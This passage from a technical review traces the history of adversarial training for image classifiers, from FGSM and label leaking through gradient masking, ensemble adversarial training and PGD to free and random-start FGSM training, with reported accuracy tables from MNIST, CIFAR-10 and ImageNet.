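Both descriptions can be right, depending on the data. Doubling all the weights and the constant doubles both the score and the penalty. If some linear classifier keeps every training image on the correct side even after the worst perturbation, larger weights widen its margin and drive the loss towards zero. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that gradient descent then brings the loss towards zero at any constant step size, although this takes extremely long on some datasets. If no such classifier exists, larger weights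 also increase the loss on the images that end up on the wrong side, and the penalty never disappears. The data that Galloway and colleagues used were probably of this second kind, since 29% of the attacked test digits still fooled their trained classifier.

The penalty still affects the weights after it has faded. One dataset used by Feng and Paudice has two images, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both in the positive class, with ε = 0.25 and no constant. Ordinary training moves the weights towards a ratio of 2 to 1, while adversarial training moves towards a classifier that ignores the second pixel, because an attacker could reduce that pixel from 0.25 to zero in the first image.

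It is less clear how much better adversarial training is than weight decay. Goodfellow and colleagues applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network and found that even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, as training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed normal training but brought no benefit. Galloway and colleagues object that this is a single trial on a network whose depth the paper does not report. In their own tests on 3s and 7s, L1 weight decay with a coefficient of 3.25 reduced the FGSM error to 43%, compared with 99% for the undefended 2014 classifier, while clean error rose from 1.6% to about 4%. FGSM training reduced the FGSM error to 29% with a similar clean error.

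That is a large improvement for a kind of classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had said lacks the capacity to resist adversarial examples. But the FGSM-trained classifier relied heavily on a few pixels, and turning a small number of them white reduced its accuracy to chance. The undefended classifier resisted this attack well. The attack is outside the threat model used in FGSM training.

### The MNIST runs

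Goodfellow and colleagues expected more from deep networks than from linear classifiers. A linear classifier cannot give different outputs for different training images while also keeping its output constant near each one. A network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that does both, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

The experiment started from a strong baseline, a maxout network trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. *Maxout Networks* (2013) had reported a test error of 0.94% for this network on the harder version of MNIST, in which the classifier may not use the arrangement of the pixels. Adding the adversarial objective reduced the error to 0.84%, or from 94 mistakes to 84 on the 10,000 test digits. A count of that size can easily vary by ten through chance alone.

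The network was still making errors on the adversarial versions of its training images, so Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged it from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Error on clean validation images had levelled off while error on adversarial ones was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to choose the number of training passes. They then did five training runs on all 60,000 images, each with a different random seed. Four runs had a test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%.

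The same large network had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training, when it overfitted slightly, and an average of 0.782% over five runs with it. This difference of about 36 mistakes is better evidence of a benefit than the first comparison, though it compares an average with one reported figure. Goodfellow and colleagues called 0.782% the best result published for this version of MNIST, but said it was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier method that pretrained the network without labels.

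The effect on attacked digits was far larger. To check that the network needed adversarial examples and not just altered images, they also trained maxout networks with two kinds of random noise. In one, every pixel moved up or down by exactly ε at random. In the other, each change was a random value between −ε and ε. FGSM attacks on all four networks gave these results:

| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence on mistakes |
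|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random changes of ±ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random changes between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training on images with random noise hardly helped, because random changes often lower the loss and so seldom make an image harder to classify. Averaging the outputs of twelve ordinary maxout networks was no better as a defence, and the error was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve together.

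Adversarial examples also transferred between the two networks. Those made for the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and those made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. The first result is odd because transferred examples usually fool a network less often than a white-box attack does, but here they did so slightly more often, 19.6% against 17.9%. The gap is small, but it suggests that the trained network's gradients had become less useful for finding its weaknesses. Multi-step attacks later broke networks trained this way.

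Szegedy and colleagues had improved accuracy on clean inputs only by perturbing the inner layers as well as the input. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the input usually worked better. When they perturbed hidden units whose output had no upper limit, training made those outputs so large that the perturbation hardly mattered.

### Further runs in 2015

Nøkland tested whether the benefit depended on maxout units or dropout. He trained plain ReLU networks on FGSM examples alone with ε = 0.08 and reached an average error of 0.78% over five runs, compared with a published 1.40% for ordinary training. With logistic units, the error fell from 1.60% to 0.95%. He had used the test set in his first experiments, so these error rates may be slightly too low.

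The gain in clean accuracy was less reliable on photographs. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the error of Nøkland's convolutional network from 14.50% to 13.62% with one way of preprocessing the images, but raised it from 15.65% to 17.09% with another. With the first kind of preprocessing, dropout alone gave an error of 12.97%, and dropout combined with adversarial training gave 12.55%.

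Other methods soon reported lower errors on MNIST than FGSM. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) replaced the maximum norm with the Euclidean norm and reported an error of 0.78% on the maxout task, where FGSM had given 0.84%, without tuning the perturbation size for that network. In October 2015, Nøkland listed two published methods with errors of 0.64% (Miyato and colleagues) and 0.61% (the ladder network). The ladder network did not use adversarial examples.

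The evidence for robustness in these papers is weaker than the evidence on clean accuracy. Nøkland made FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 on one ordinary network and tried them on others. They fooled a second ordinary network 22% of the time and an adversarially trained one 4% of the time. This is a weak test, because the transferred attack failed on 78% of images even without a defence. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) collected 1,203 adversarial examples that fooled its ordinary MNIST network. Its adversarially trained networks classified many of them correctly and also beat the ordinary network's clean accuracy of 99.09%. The paper also found that it was harder to make new adversarial examples against the trained networks, which is a more relevant test than reusing old ones.

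Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, however, found that further training on FGSM examples made networks on MNIST less robust. They measured robustness with DeepFool, their multi-step attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. They blamed the result on excessively large perturbations, and their measurements make this plausible. To fool a convolutional MNIST network on 90% of the digits, FGSM needed perturbations about as long, in Euclidean terms, as the images themselves, while DeepFool's were a fifth of that length. A network that trains on FGSM's heavily altered digits may be learning to handle images far beyond the point where its answer first changes.

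### Confidence on the remaining mistakes

Goodfellow and colleagues called it unfortunate that the adversarially trained network was still highly confident when it was wrong. Its average confidence on the FGSM examples it misclassified was 81.4%, down from 97.6% for the ordinary network. Training with noise had not produced any such drop. But the two averages cover different sets of images, since the ordinary network misclassified about 8,900 of the 10,000 digits and the adversarially trained one about 1,800. Some of the drop may also come from the attack, because if training has moved the decision boundary further from the images, a perturbation of the same size pushes fewer of them far into the wrong class.

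The average also doesn't show how much confidence varied between mistakes. The network could have been about 81% confident in each mistake, or almost 100% confident in four fifths of them and close to 10% in the rest. A user who rejected predictions below 90% confidence would catch every mistake in the first case but accept about four fifths of them in the second. The paper does not report which case is closer to the actual results.

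The paper also doesn't give the network's confidence on the FGSM examples it classified correctly, so readers can't tell how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A confidence threshold could remove some mistakes while rejecting few right answers if the network was 99% confident when right, but it might be useless if the network was 81% confident when right, the same as when it was wrong.

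The missing figure also matters for calibration. The trained network classified 82.1% of the attacked digits correctly. A network with that accuracy would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 82.1%, and its average confidence on mistakes would then also be 82.1%. The trained network's average confidence of 81.4% on mistakes therefore doesn't by itself show that it was overconfident. If it was 99% confident in its correct answers, its average confidence over all attacked digits was about 96% and its ECE was about 0.14. The ordinary network had an accuracy of 10.6% and an average confidence of 97.6% on its mistakes, so its ECE under attack must have been at least 0.77, whatever its confidence in its correct answers. Adversarial training may therefore have improved calibration a good deal under this attack, mainly by making the network right more often.

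### The RBF network as a contrast

The shallow RBF network erred on 55.4% of FGSM examples, far more than the adversarially trained maxout network, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. Each class has its own formula:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \exp\bigl((x-\mu)^\top \beta\,(x-\mu)\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ is the stored centre, and the matrix $\beta$ makes the exponent more negative the farther the image is from $\mu$. In the simplest case, the probability at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2}$, which is 61% at a distance of 0.7 and 1.2% at 2.1. These values happen to be close to the network's average confidence on clean digits and on its mistakes, respectively.

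These ten probabilities are not normalized, so they need not add up to one, and the comparison with 81.4% mixes two meanings of confidence. Suppose one class gets 0.012 and the other nine get 0.001 each. Dividing each by the total of 0.021 would raise the confidence in the same prediction from 1.2% to 57%.

Separate outputs are probably only part of the explanation. When Goodfellow and colleagues repeated their random-noise test on a maxout network with ten independent outputs instead of softmax, it still assigned some digit a probability above 50% on 68% of the images, with an average confidence of 87.9%. That was better than with softmax, but the RBF network had made no such errors. The way an RBF unit's response falls with distance seems to matter more. A later theorem shows that confidence can fall to its minimum far from the training data even with normalized outputs.

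The RBF network's average confidence on its mistakes was 1.2%, so at most 2.4% of them can have a confidence of 50% or more, and a 50% threshold would reject the rest. But its average confidence on clean digits was only 60.6%, so the same threshold would probably reject many of those too. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a trade-off between precision and recall. RBF units miss many valid digits, while linear units respond to any input that lies in the right direction, even an unfamiliar one.

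## Why single-step training failed against stronger attacks (2016 to 2018)

Until 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small networks and small images, and had mostly tested it with single-step attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to ImageNet and also tested the network with multi-step attacks. The network classified most images correctly under single-step attacks, but it did hardly better than an undefended network under multi-step attacks.

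### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large Google image classifier, on 50 machines. Each machine worked through batches of 32 images. In every batch the program replaced 16 images with adversarial versions that it had just computed from the current weights. The loss for a batch was

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} L(\theta,x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\right)$$

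with $m$ = 32 images, $k$ = 16 of them adversarial, and λ = 0.3. The adversarial half of the batch therefore carried 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total weight, compared with 50% in the 2014 experiments. The program also drew a new ε for each image, between 0 and 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. With a fixed ε, the network had become robust only to perturbations of that one size.

Their preferred attack was a variant of FGSM. Instead of raising the loss for the true label, this least-likely-class attack lowers the loss for $y_{LL}$, the class to which the network gives the smallest probability:

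$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\bigr)$$

It needs one gradient, like FGSM, but not the true label. The iterative versions of both attacks move each pixel value by 1 at a time, recompute the gradient after every step and keep the total change within ε. At ε = 16 they take 20 steps. The accuracies under attack were as follows:

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
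|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Single-step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
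| Iterative FGSM | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against iterative FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took much more computation and brought no benefit. They thought much larger networks might be necessary. Doubling the filters in each layer brought accuracy under single-step attacks close to clean accuracy, but no network they trained came close under iterative attacks.

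Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by just under one percentage point, whereas adversarial training had raised it on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset. ImageNet classifiers usually make many errors even on their training images, so a regularizer can lower their accuracy.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" suggested that networks had some protection against iterative attacks because those attacks transferred poorly from one network to another. When two copies of Inception v3 were trained from different random starts, 56% to 58% of the single-step FGSM examples that fooled one copy also fooled the other, compared with only 13% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. An attacker without access to the weights would therefore do best with single-step examples, which the adversarially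 trained network seemed to resist.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% on attacked ones, reaching 88.7% at ε = 8.

Label leaking occurs when a network learns to infer the true label from the adversarial perturbation. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. For a linear classifier with two classes, there are only two possible perturbations, one for each class, so the perturbation alone is enough to identify the label. The linear classifier itself can't use this information, because the perturbation always lowers its score for the true class. A deep network can learn to detect such a pattern separately, and training on FGSM examples rewards it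 for doing so.

Kurakin and colleagues consider a label leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognize.

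Replacing the true label with the network's own prediction also stops the leak, and they recommended this for testing, but training with it barely helped. A network trained that way scored 40.0% to 43.2% under FGSM, compared with 36.7% to 40.7% without adversarial training. Networks trained with the least likely class or a random class as the target scored 72% to 77%.

Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the FGSM-trained MNIST network of 2014 and found label leaking there too, but on at most 79 of the 10,000 test examples. Leaking could therefore have lowered the network's reported error rate under attack by at most 0.79 percentage points.

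### The degenerate minimum

Avoiding the true label did not solve the larger problem, since the ImageNet network that failed against iterative attacks had trained on the least-likely-class attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, offered an explanation. Single-step training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with the loss at the FGSM example:

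$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[L(\theta,\,x_{\text{FGSM}},\,y)\bigr]$$

The weights θ affect this value twice, because they determine both how the network classifies the altered image and which altered image FGSM produces. A robust network makes the value small because no perturbation within the budget causes a large loss:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

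A network can also make it small by having gradients that lead FGSM to a harmless perturbation, while damaging ones remain:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues called this outcome a degenerate minimum. It is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the network's gradients are a poor guide to finding them.

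A toy image with a single pixel shows how little it takes. The attacker may change the pixel by up to 1 in either direction, and the loss runs in straight lines between these points:

| Change to the pixel | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

Overall, the loss rises from left to right, but it falls slightly around the original image. The gradient there is negative, so FGSM changes the pixel by −1, where the loss is only 0.1. Training then has almost no error to correct, although a change of +1 would produce a loss of 3.0.

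This argument proves that such a solution exists, but training may not find it. To check whether it does, Tramèr and colleagues tested the adversarially trained ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. They attacked 1,000 test images with the single-step least-likely-class attack and compared its loss with that of a strong iterative attack, which they used as an estimate of the unknown maximum. The ratio of the single-step loss to the iterative loss was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The single-step attack approximated the maximum poorly on both networks, and adversarial training had made the approximation much worse.

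The directions of the two perturbations also became less similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the trained network's loss had not become flat around each image, as it would in a robust network. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the original image and much larger losses further away.

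The clearest evidence came from transferred attacks, which are computed on one network and used against another. The trained network misclassified 22.0% of clean images. At ε = 16, a single-step attack computed on the network itself raised the error rate to 26.6%, while the same attack computed on Inception v4, an undefended network, raised it to 36.3%. The ordinary Inception v3 showed the opposite pattern, with 69.6% errors under the direct attack and 43.8% under the attack from Inception v4. The FGSM-trained network of 2014 had also made slightly more errors on transferred examples than on direct ones.

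Examples computed on the trained network were also weak against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. If the trained network had only learned to recognize its own adversarial examples, those examples should still have fooled a network that had not been trained on any.

Another measurement suggests that the protection was real for only some images. For each of 500 images, Tramèr and colleagues looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations, all roughly aligned with the gradient, that would fool the network. With ε at 10 or more, they found none for about 80% of the images. For most of the others, they found at least 90.

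Gradient masking also appeared on MNIST, where the approximation ratio for one convolutional network fell from 17% to 0%. FGSM was computed from the predicted label in those runs, so label leaking can't have caused the masking. A fully connected network kept a ratio of 16%. A convolutional network that randomly dropped input pixels during training kept 8%, compared with 1% without the dropped pixels.

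Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, later examined when masking begins. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and compared its average loss under FGSM and under a multi-step attack. After 4,000 training iterations the two losses were close. The network's logits for FGSM and multi-step examples began to diverge after about 8,000 iterations, and by 60,000 the two losses were far apart because FGSM could no longer raise the loss much. Other researchers studied an abrupt form of this failure, called catastrophic overfitting.

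### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading gradients occur mainly in a small region around each image, an attacker can step out of that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0,I)), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y)\bigr)$$

The attack first moves every pixel value up or down by α at random, then uses the remaining budget for an ordinary FGSM step from the new position. It still computes only one gradient.

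On the toy image with α = 0.5, the random step lands on −0.5 or 0.5. Both points lie outside the misleading region and have a positive gradient, so the second step moves the pixel up by 0.5. The attack finishes at 0 with a loss of 1.0 or at 1 with a loss of 3.0. The average loss is 2.0, compared with 0.1 for FGSM.

This attack wastes a good deal of its budget. With ε = 16 and α = 8, a pixel value whose random move agrees with the gradient changes by the full 16. One whose random move disagrees returns to where it started. About half the values therefore don't change at all. Nevertheless, the attack was stronger against every ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues tried:

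| Network | Training | Error, single step | Error, random step first | Error, two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Adversarial | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

A random step followed by one gradient step fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 more often than two gradient steps did. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. Two gradient steps worked better on their other adversarially trained network, Inception ResNet v2, so the conclusion doesn't extend to it.

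Adding a random step before FGSM does not always expose masking either. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, and its accuracy was 95.1% under plain FGSM and 95.0% with the random step first. A multi-step attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a convolutional MNIST network on the new attack. The network reached more than 90% accuracy on examples made with the random step, but 18.0% under a 20-step attack.

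### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy called ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, the program randomly picks either the network in training or one of a few fixed, already trained networks, and computes the adversarial examples on it. Changing the weights of the network in training can't weaken an attack computed on a different network.

Ensemble adversarial training can require less computation than ordinary single-step training. The fixed networks never change, so a program can compute their gradients for the whole training set once and store them. With two fixed networks, only about one batch in three then needs a new attack. But Tramèr and colleagues didn't store the gradients, and their Inception v3 networks needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the single-step network.

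They tested the results with 20 transferred attacks, which they computed on networks that had played no part in the training. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of the 20:

| Network | Training | Clean error | Direct single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
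| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Error rates under transferred attacks fell by about 7 percentage points for both networks, and clean accuracy dropped slightly. Adding a third fixed network hardly helped against transferred attacks and made direct attacks much more effective, because the network being trained was trained on fewer examples computed on itself. Gradient masking also weakened. The approximation ratio of the Inception v3 networks rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and 18% with three, close to the 19% of an ordinary network.

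The Inception ResNet v2 network then took first place among 70 entries in the opening round of the public NIPS 2017 contest on defences against adversarial attacks. It classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The organizers had chosen easy images, 97.9% of which the network classified correctly when they were not attacked, and the attackers had no access to its weights. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, and most of the leading entries in the final round built on it. The winner of that round also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% under some of the attacks. Another entry, which randomly altered each image before passing it to the published network, never fell below 53.6%.

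White-box attacks still broke ensemble-trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues reported that these networks had error rates similar to those of the single-step network under the iterative and random-step attacks. The single-step network's error rate under the random-step attack was 64.8%. Mądry and colleagues wrote that a multi-step attack reliably finds adversarial examples for ensemble-trained networks, and Vivek and Babu wrote the same in 2020. These results are consistent with the theoretical guarantee that Tramèr and colleagues gave for their method. The guarantee bounds the error under a future attack only if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the transferred attacks used in training, so it does not cover direct multi-step attacks, which are much stronger.

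### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues kept the adversarial examples tied to the network in training and improved the search instead. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an image $x$ runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point $x^0$ by changing each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
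3. If any value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program has taken $k$ steps.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\bigr)$$

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST. Suppose a CIFAR-10 pixel has a value of 100 and the random start puts it at 105. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have changed, the value can come down again. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't make this correction.

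PGD works like the iterative FGSM that Kurakin and colleagues had used, but with a random start. The random start matters for the same reason as the random step in the attack of Tramèr and colleagues, but it doesn't guarantee success. On the toy image, a search that starts at −0.5 with steps of 0.25 gets stuck near the small peak at −0.1 and never finds a loss above about 1, while one that starts at 0.5 reaches the maximum of 3.0. Attackers therefore often run PGD from several starting points and keep the best result.

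To test how much the starting point matters on real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, often nearly perpendicular to each other, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the largest loss that any attack using only gradients could find, and conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that the experiment can't exclude rare perturbations with a much higher loss.

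### FGSM training and PGD training compared

Mądry and colleagues trained the same kinds of network in three ways. The PGD test used 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10:

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM | 92.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD | 98.8% | 95.6% | 93.2% |
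| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

On both datasets, the FGSM-trained network classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images and got every PGD example wrong. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to label leaking, because FGSM produces a narrow set of examples to which a network can overfit. Their transfer tests also suggest gradient masking. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples made using its own gradients, but only 53.7% of those made using an ordinary network of the same size. They considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train on when ε is small, because the loss is then often close to linear over the allowed range.

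PGD training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 points and still left more than half the test images vulnerable to attack. The network had learned to resist attacks on its training images, but much of that resistance did not carry over to new ones. Its average loss on the adversarial examples it trained on was only 0.0218, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the true label, so a poor search for adversarial examples during training doesn't seem to be the main reason for its vulnerability.

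Network size mattered more in PGD training than in ordinary training. A smaller CIFAR-10 network reached 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% under PGD, and its loss on adversarial training examples stayed at 1.11. On MNIST, the smallest networks learned to classify digits in ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label. This partly supports the guess by Kurakin and colleagues that resisting iterative attacks takes larger networks.

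The MNIST result held up fairly well under longer attacks, with PGD lowering the accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3% when run with 100 steps and 20 restarts. But MNIST is unusually easy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that more than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are fully black or fully white, and that only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes most perturbations of up to 0.3. When they added this rounding to a network with no adversarial training, an iterative attack caused an error rate of at most 11.4%.

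Mądry and colleagues found that their network had learned something similar. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which did little more than set pixels below some threshold to zero. This defence is specific to the threat model. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees, both networks still classified more than 95% of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 65% when an iterative attack followed the rotation.

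The thresholds also caused some gradient masking. When perturbations were limited by Euclidean distance, PGD found few adversarial examples for the MNIST network, even when the limit was large enough to change what digit a person would see. An attack that uses only the network's answers, without gradients, did much better. Mądry and colleagues concluded that PGD had overestimated the network's robustness to such perturbations.

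### The cost of more steps

Training on $k$-step examples needs $k$ gradients to build each example and one more to update the weights, or $k+1$ in all. Single-step training needs two. The ratio is

$$\frac{k+1}{2}$$

For one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this gives:

| Training | Gradients per image | Gradients per pass | Cost relative to single-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 50,000 | 0.5 |
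| Single-step | 2 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Two-step | 3 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Seven-step | 8 | 400,000 | 4 |
| 40-step | 41 | 2,050,000 | 20.5 |

Seven-step training takes four times as much computation as single-step training and eight times as much as ordinary training. This is an inconvenience on CIFAR-10 but a bigger problem on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained on about 240 million ImageNet images, counting repeats, over 150,000 iterations. Because they attacked only half of each batch, they needed roughly 360 million gradient computations. Seven-step training on every image would have needed about 1.92 billion.

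Wang and Zhang (2018) used 8 graphics processors for the single-step method in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, while two earlier efforts to train robust ImageNet networks had used 53 and 128.

They also tested whether all seven steps were necessary. On CIFAR-10, they compared training with the usual seven steps of size 2 to training with two steps of size 8, both from a random start. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the seven-step network had an accuracy of 47.2% and the two-step network 46.2%. Their clean accuracies were 88.0% and 88.2%, respectively. The weaker two-step attack produced almost the same robustness with three eighths of the computation.

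Wang and Zhang then trained with a single-step attack, keeping the random start and aiming at the most confusing class, the wrong class with the highest probability. They reported that these two changes alone prevented label leaking and gradient masking and made a CIFAR-10 network about as robust as seven-step training did. Tramèr and colleagues had also combined a random start with a single gradient, on MNIST, but their network classified only 18.0% of images correctly under PGD. The two experiments differed in the data, the size of the perturbation budget and the choice of target, so they don't show which difference made single-step training work for Wang and Zhang.

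## The return of single-step training and its sudden collapse (2019 to 2022)

By 2018, researchers who wanted a robust network usually trained it on multi-step adversarial examples. Training with seven steps took about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. In 2019 and 2020, two groups showed that single gradient steps could make a CIFAR-10 network about as robust as the seven-step network of Mądry and colleagues. The second group also found that this robustness can disappear within an epoch or two. Much of the later research on single-step training tries to explain or prevent this collapse.

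### Free adversarial training

The backward pass that computes the weight gradient in each training update can also give the pixel gradient at almost no extra cost. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used this one pass to update both the weights and the perturbation:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
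2. Update the weights using the weight gradient.
3. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ, and clip each value to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Repeat these steps on the same batch, $m$ times in all. Then move to the next batch, with δ as its starting perturbation.

Without the replays, each image would get only one attack step before the program moved on. To keep the total computation the same, Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of passes through the data by $m$. With $m$ = 8, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25 passes in which the program uses every batch eight times in a row. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and a 20-step PGD test, they reported these results:

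| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, $m$ = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, $m$ = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, $m$ = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, $m$ = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Seven-step | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With eight replays, free training matched the robustness of seven-step training in about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, it was more accurate than seven-step training on both clean images (62.1% against 59.9%) and attacked ones (25.9% against 22.8%).

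On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues needed less than 50 hours on four GPUs to train a network with 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255. At ε = 4/255, two-step training was more accurate than free training, reaching 64.1% on clean images and 36.3% under attack, compared with 60.2% and 31.8%. But it took about three and a half times as long.

Researchers still use the method. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust networks this way, and *SORA* (2026) includes it among its baselines.

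### FGSM with a random start

Free training takes FGSM steps of the full size ε, yet its networks withstood PGD and those from plain FGSM training did not. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, looked for the reason. They noticed that free training begins each attack from the previous perturbation, whereas FGSM begins from the clean image. When a new batch arrives, the previous perturbation belongs to different images, so it is unlikely to be an especially good place to start. They guessed that any nonzero start would help, and went back to FGSM training with a random one. For each batch, the program runs four lines:

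1. $\delta \leftarrow \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$. Each pixel value gets its own random shift within the budget.
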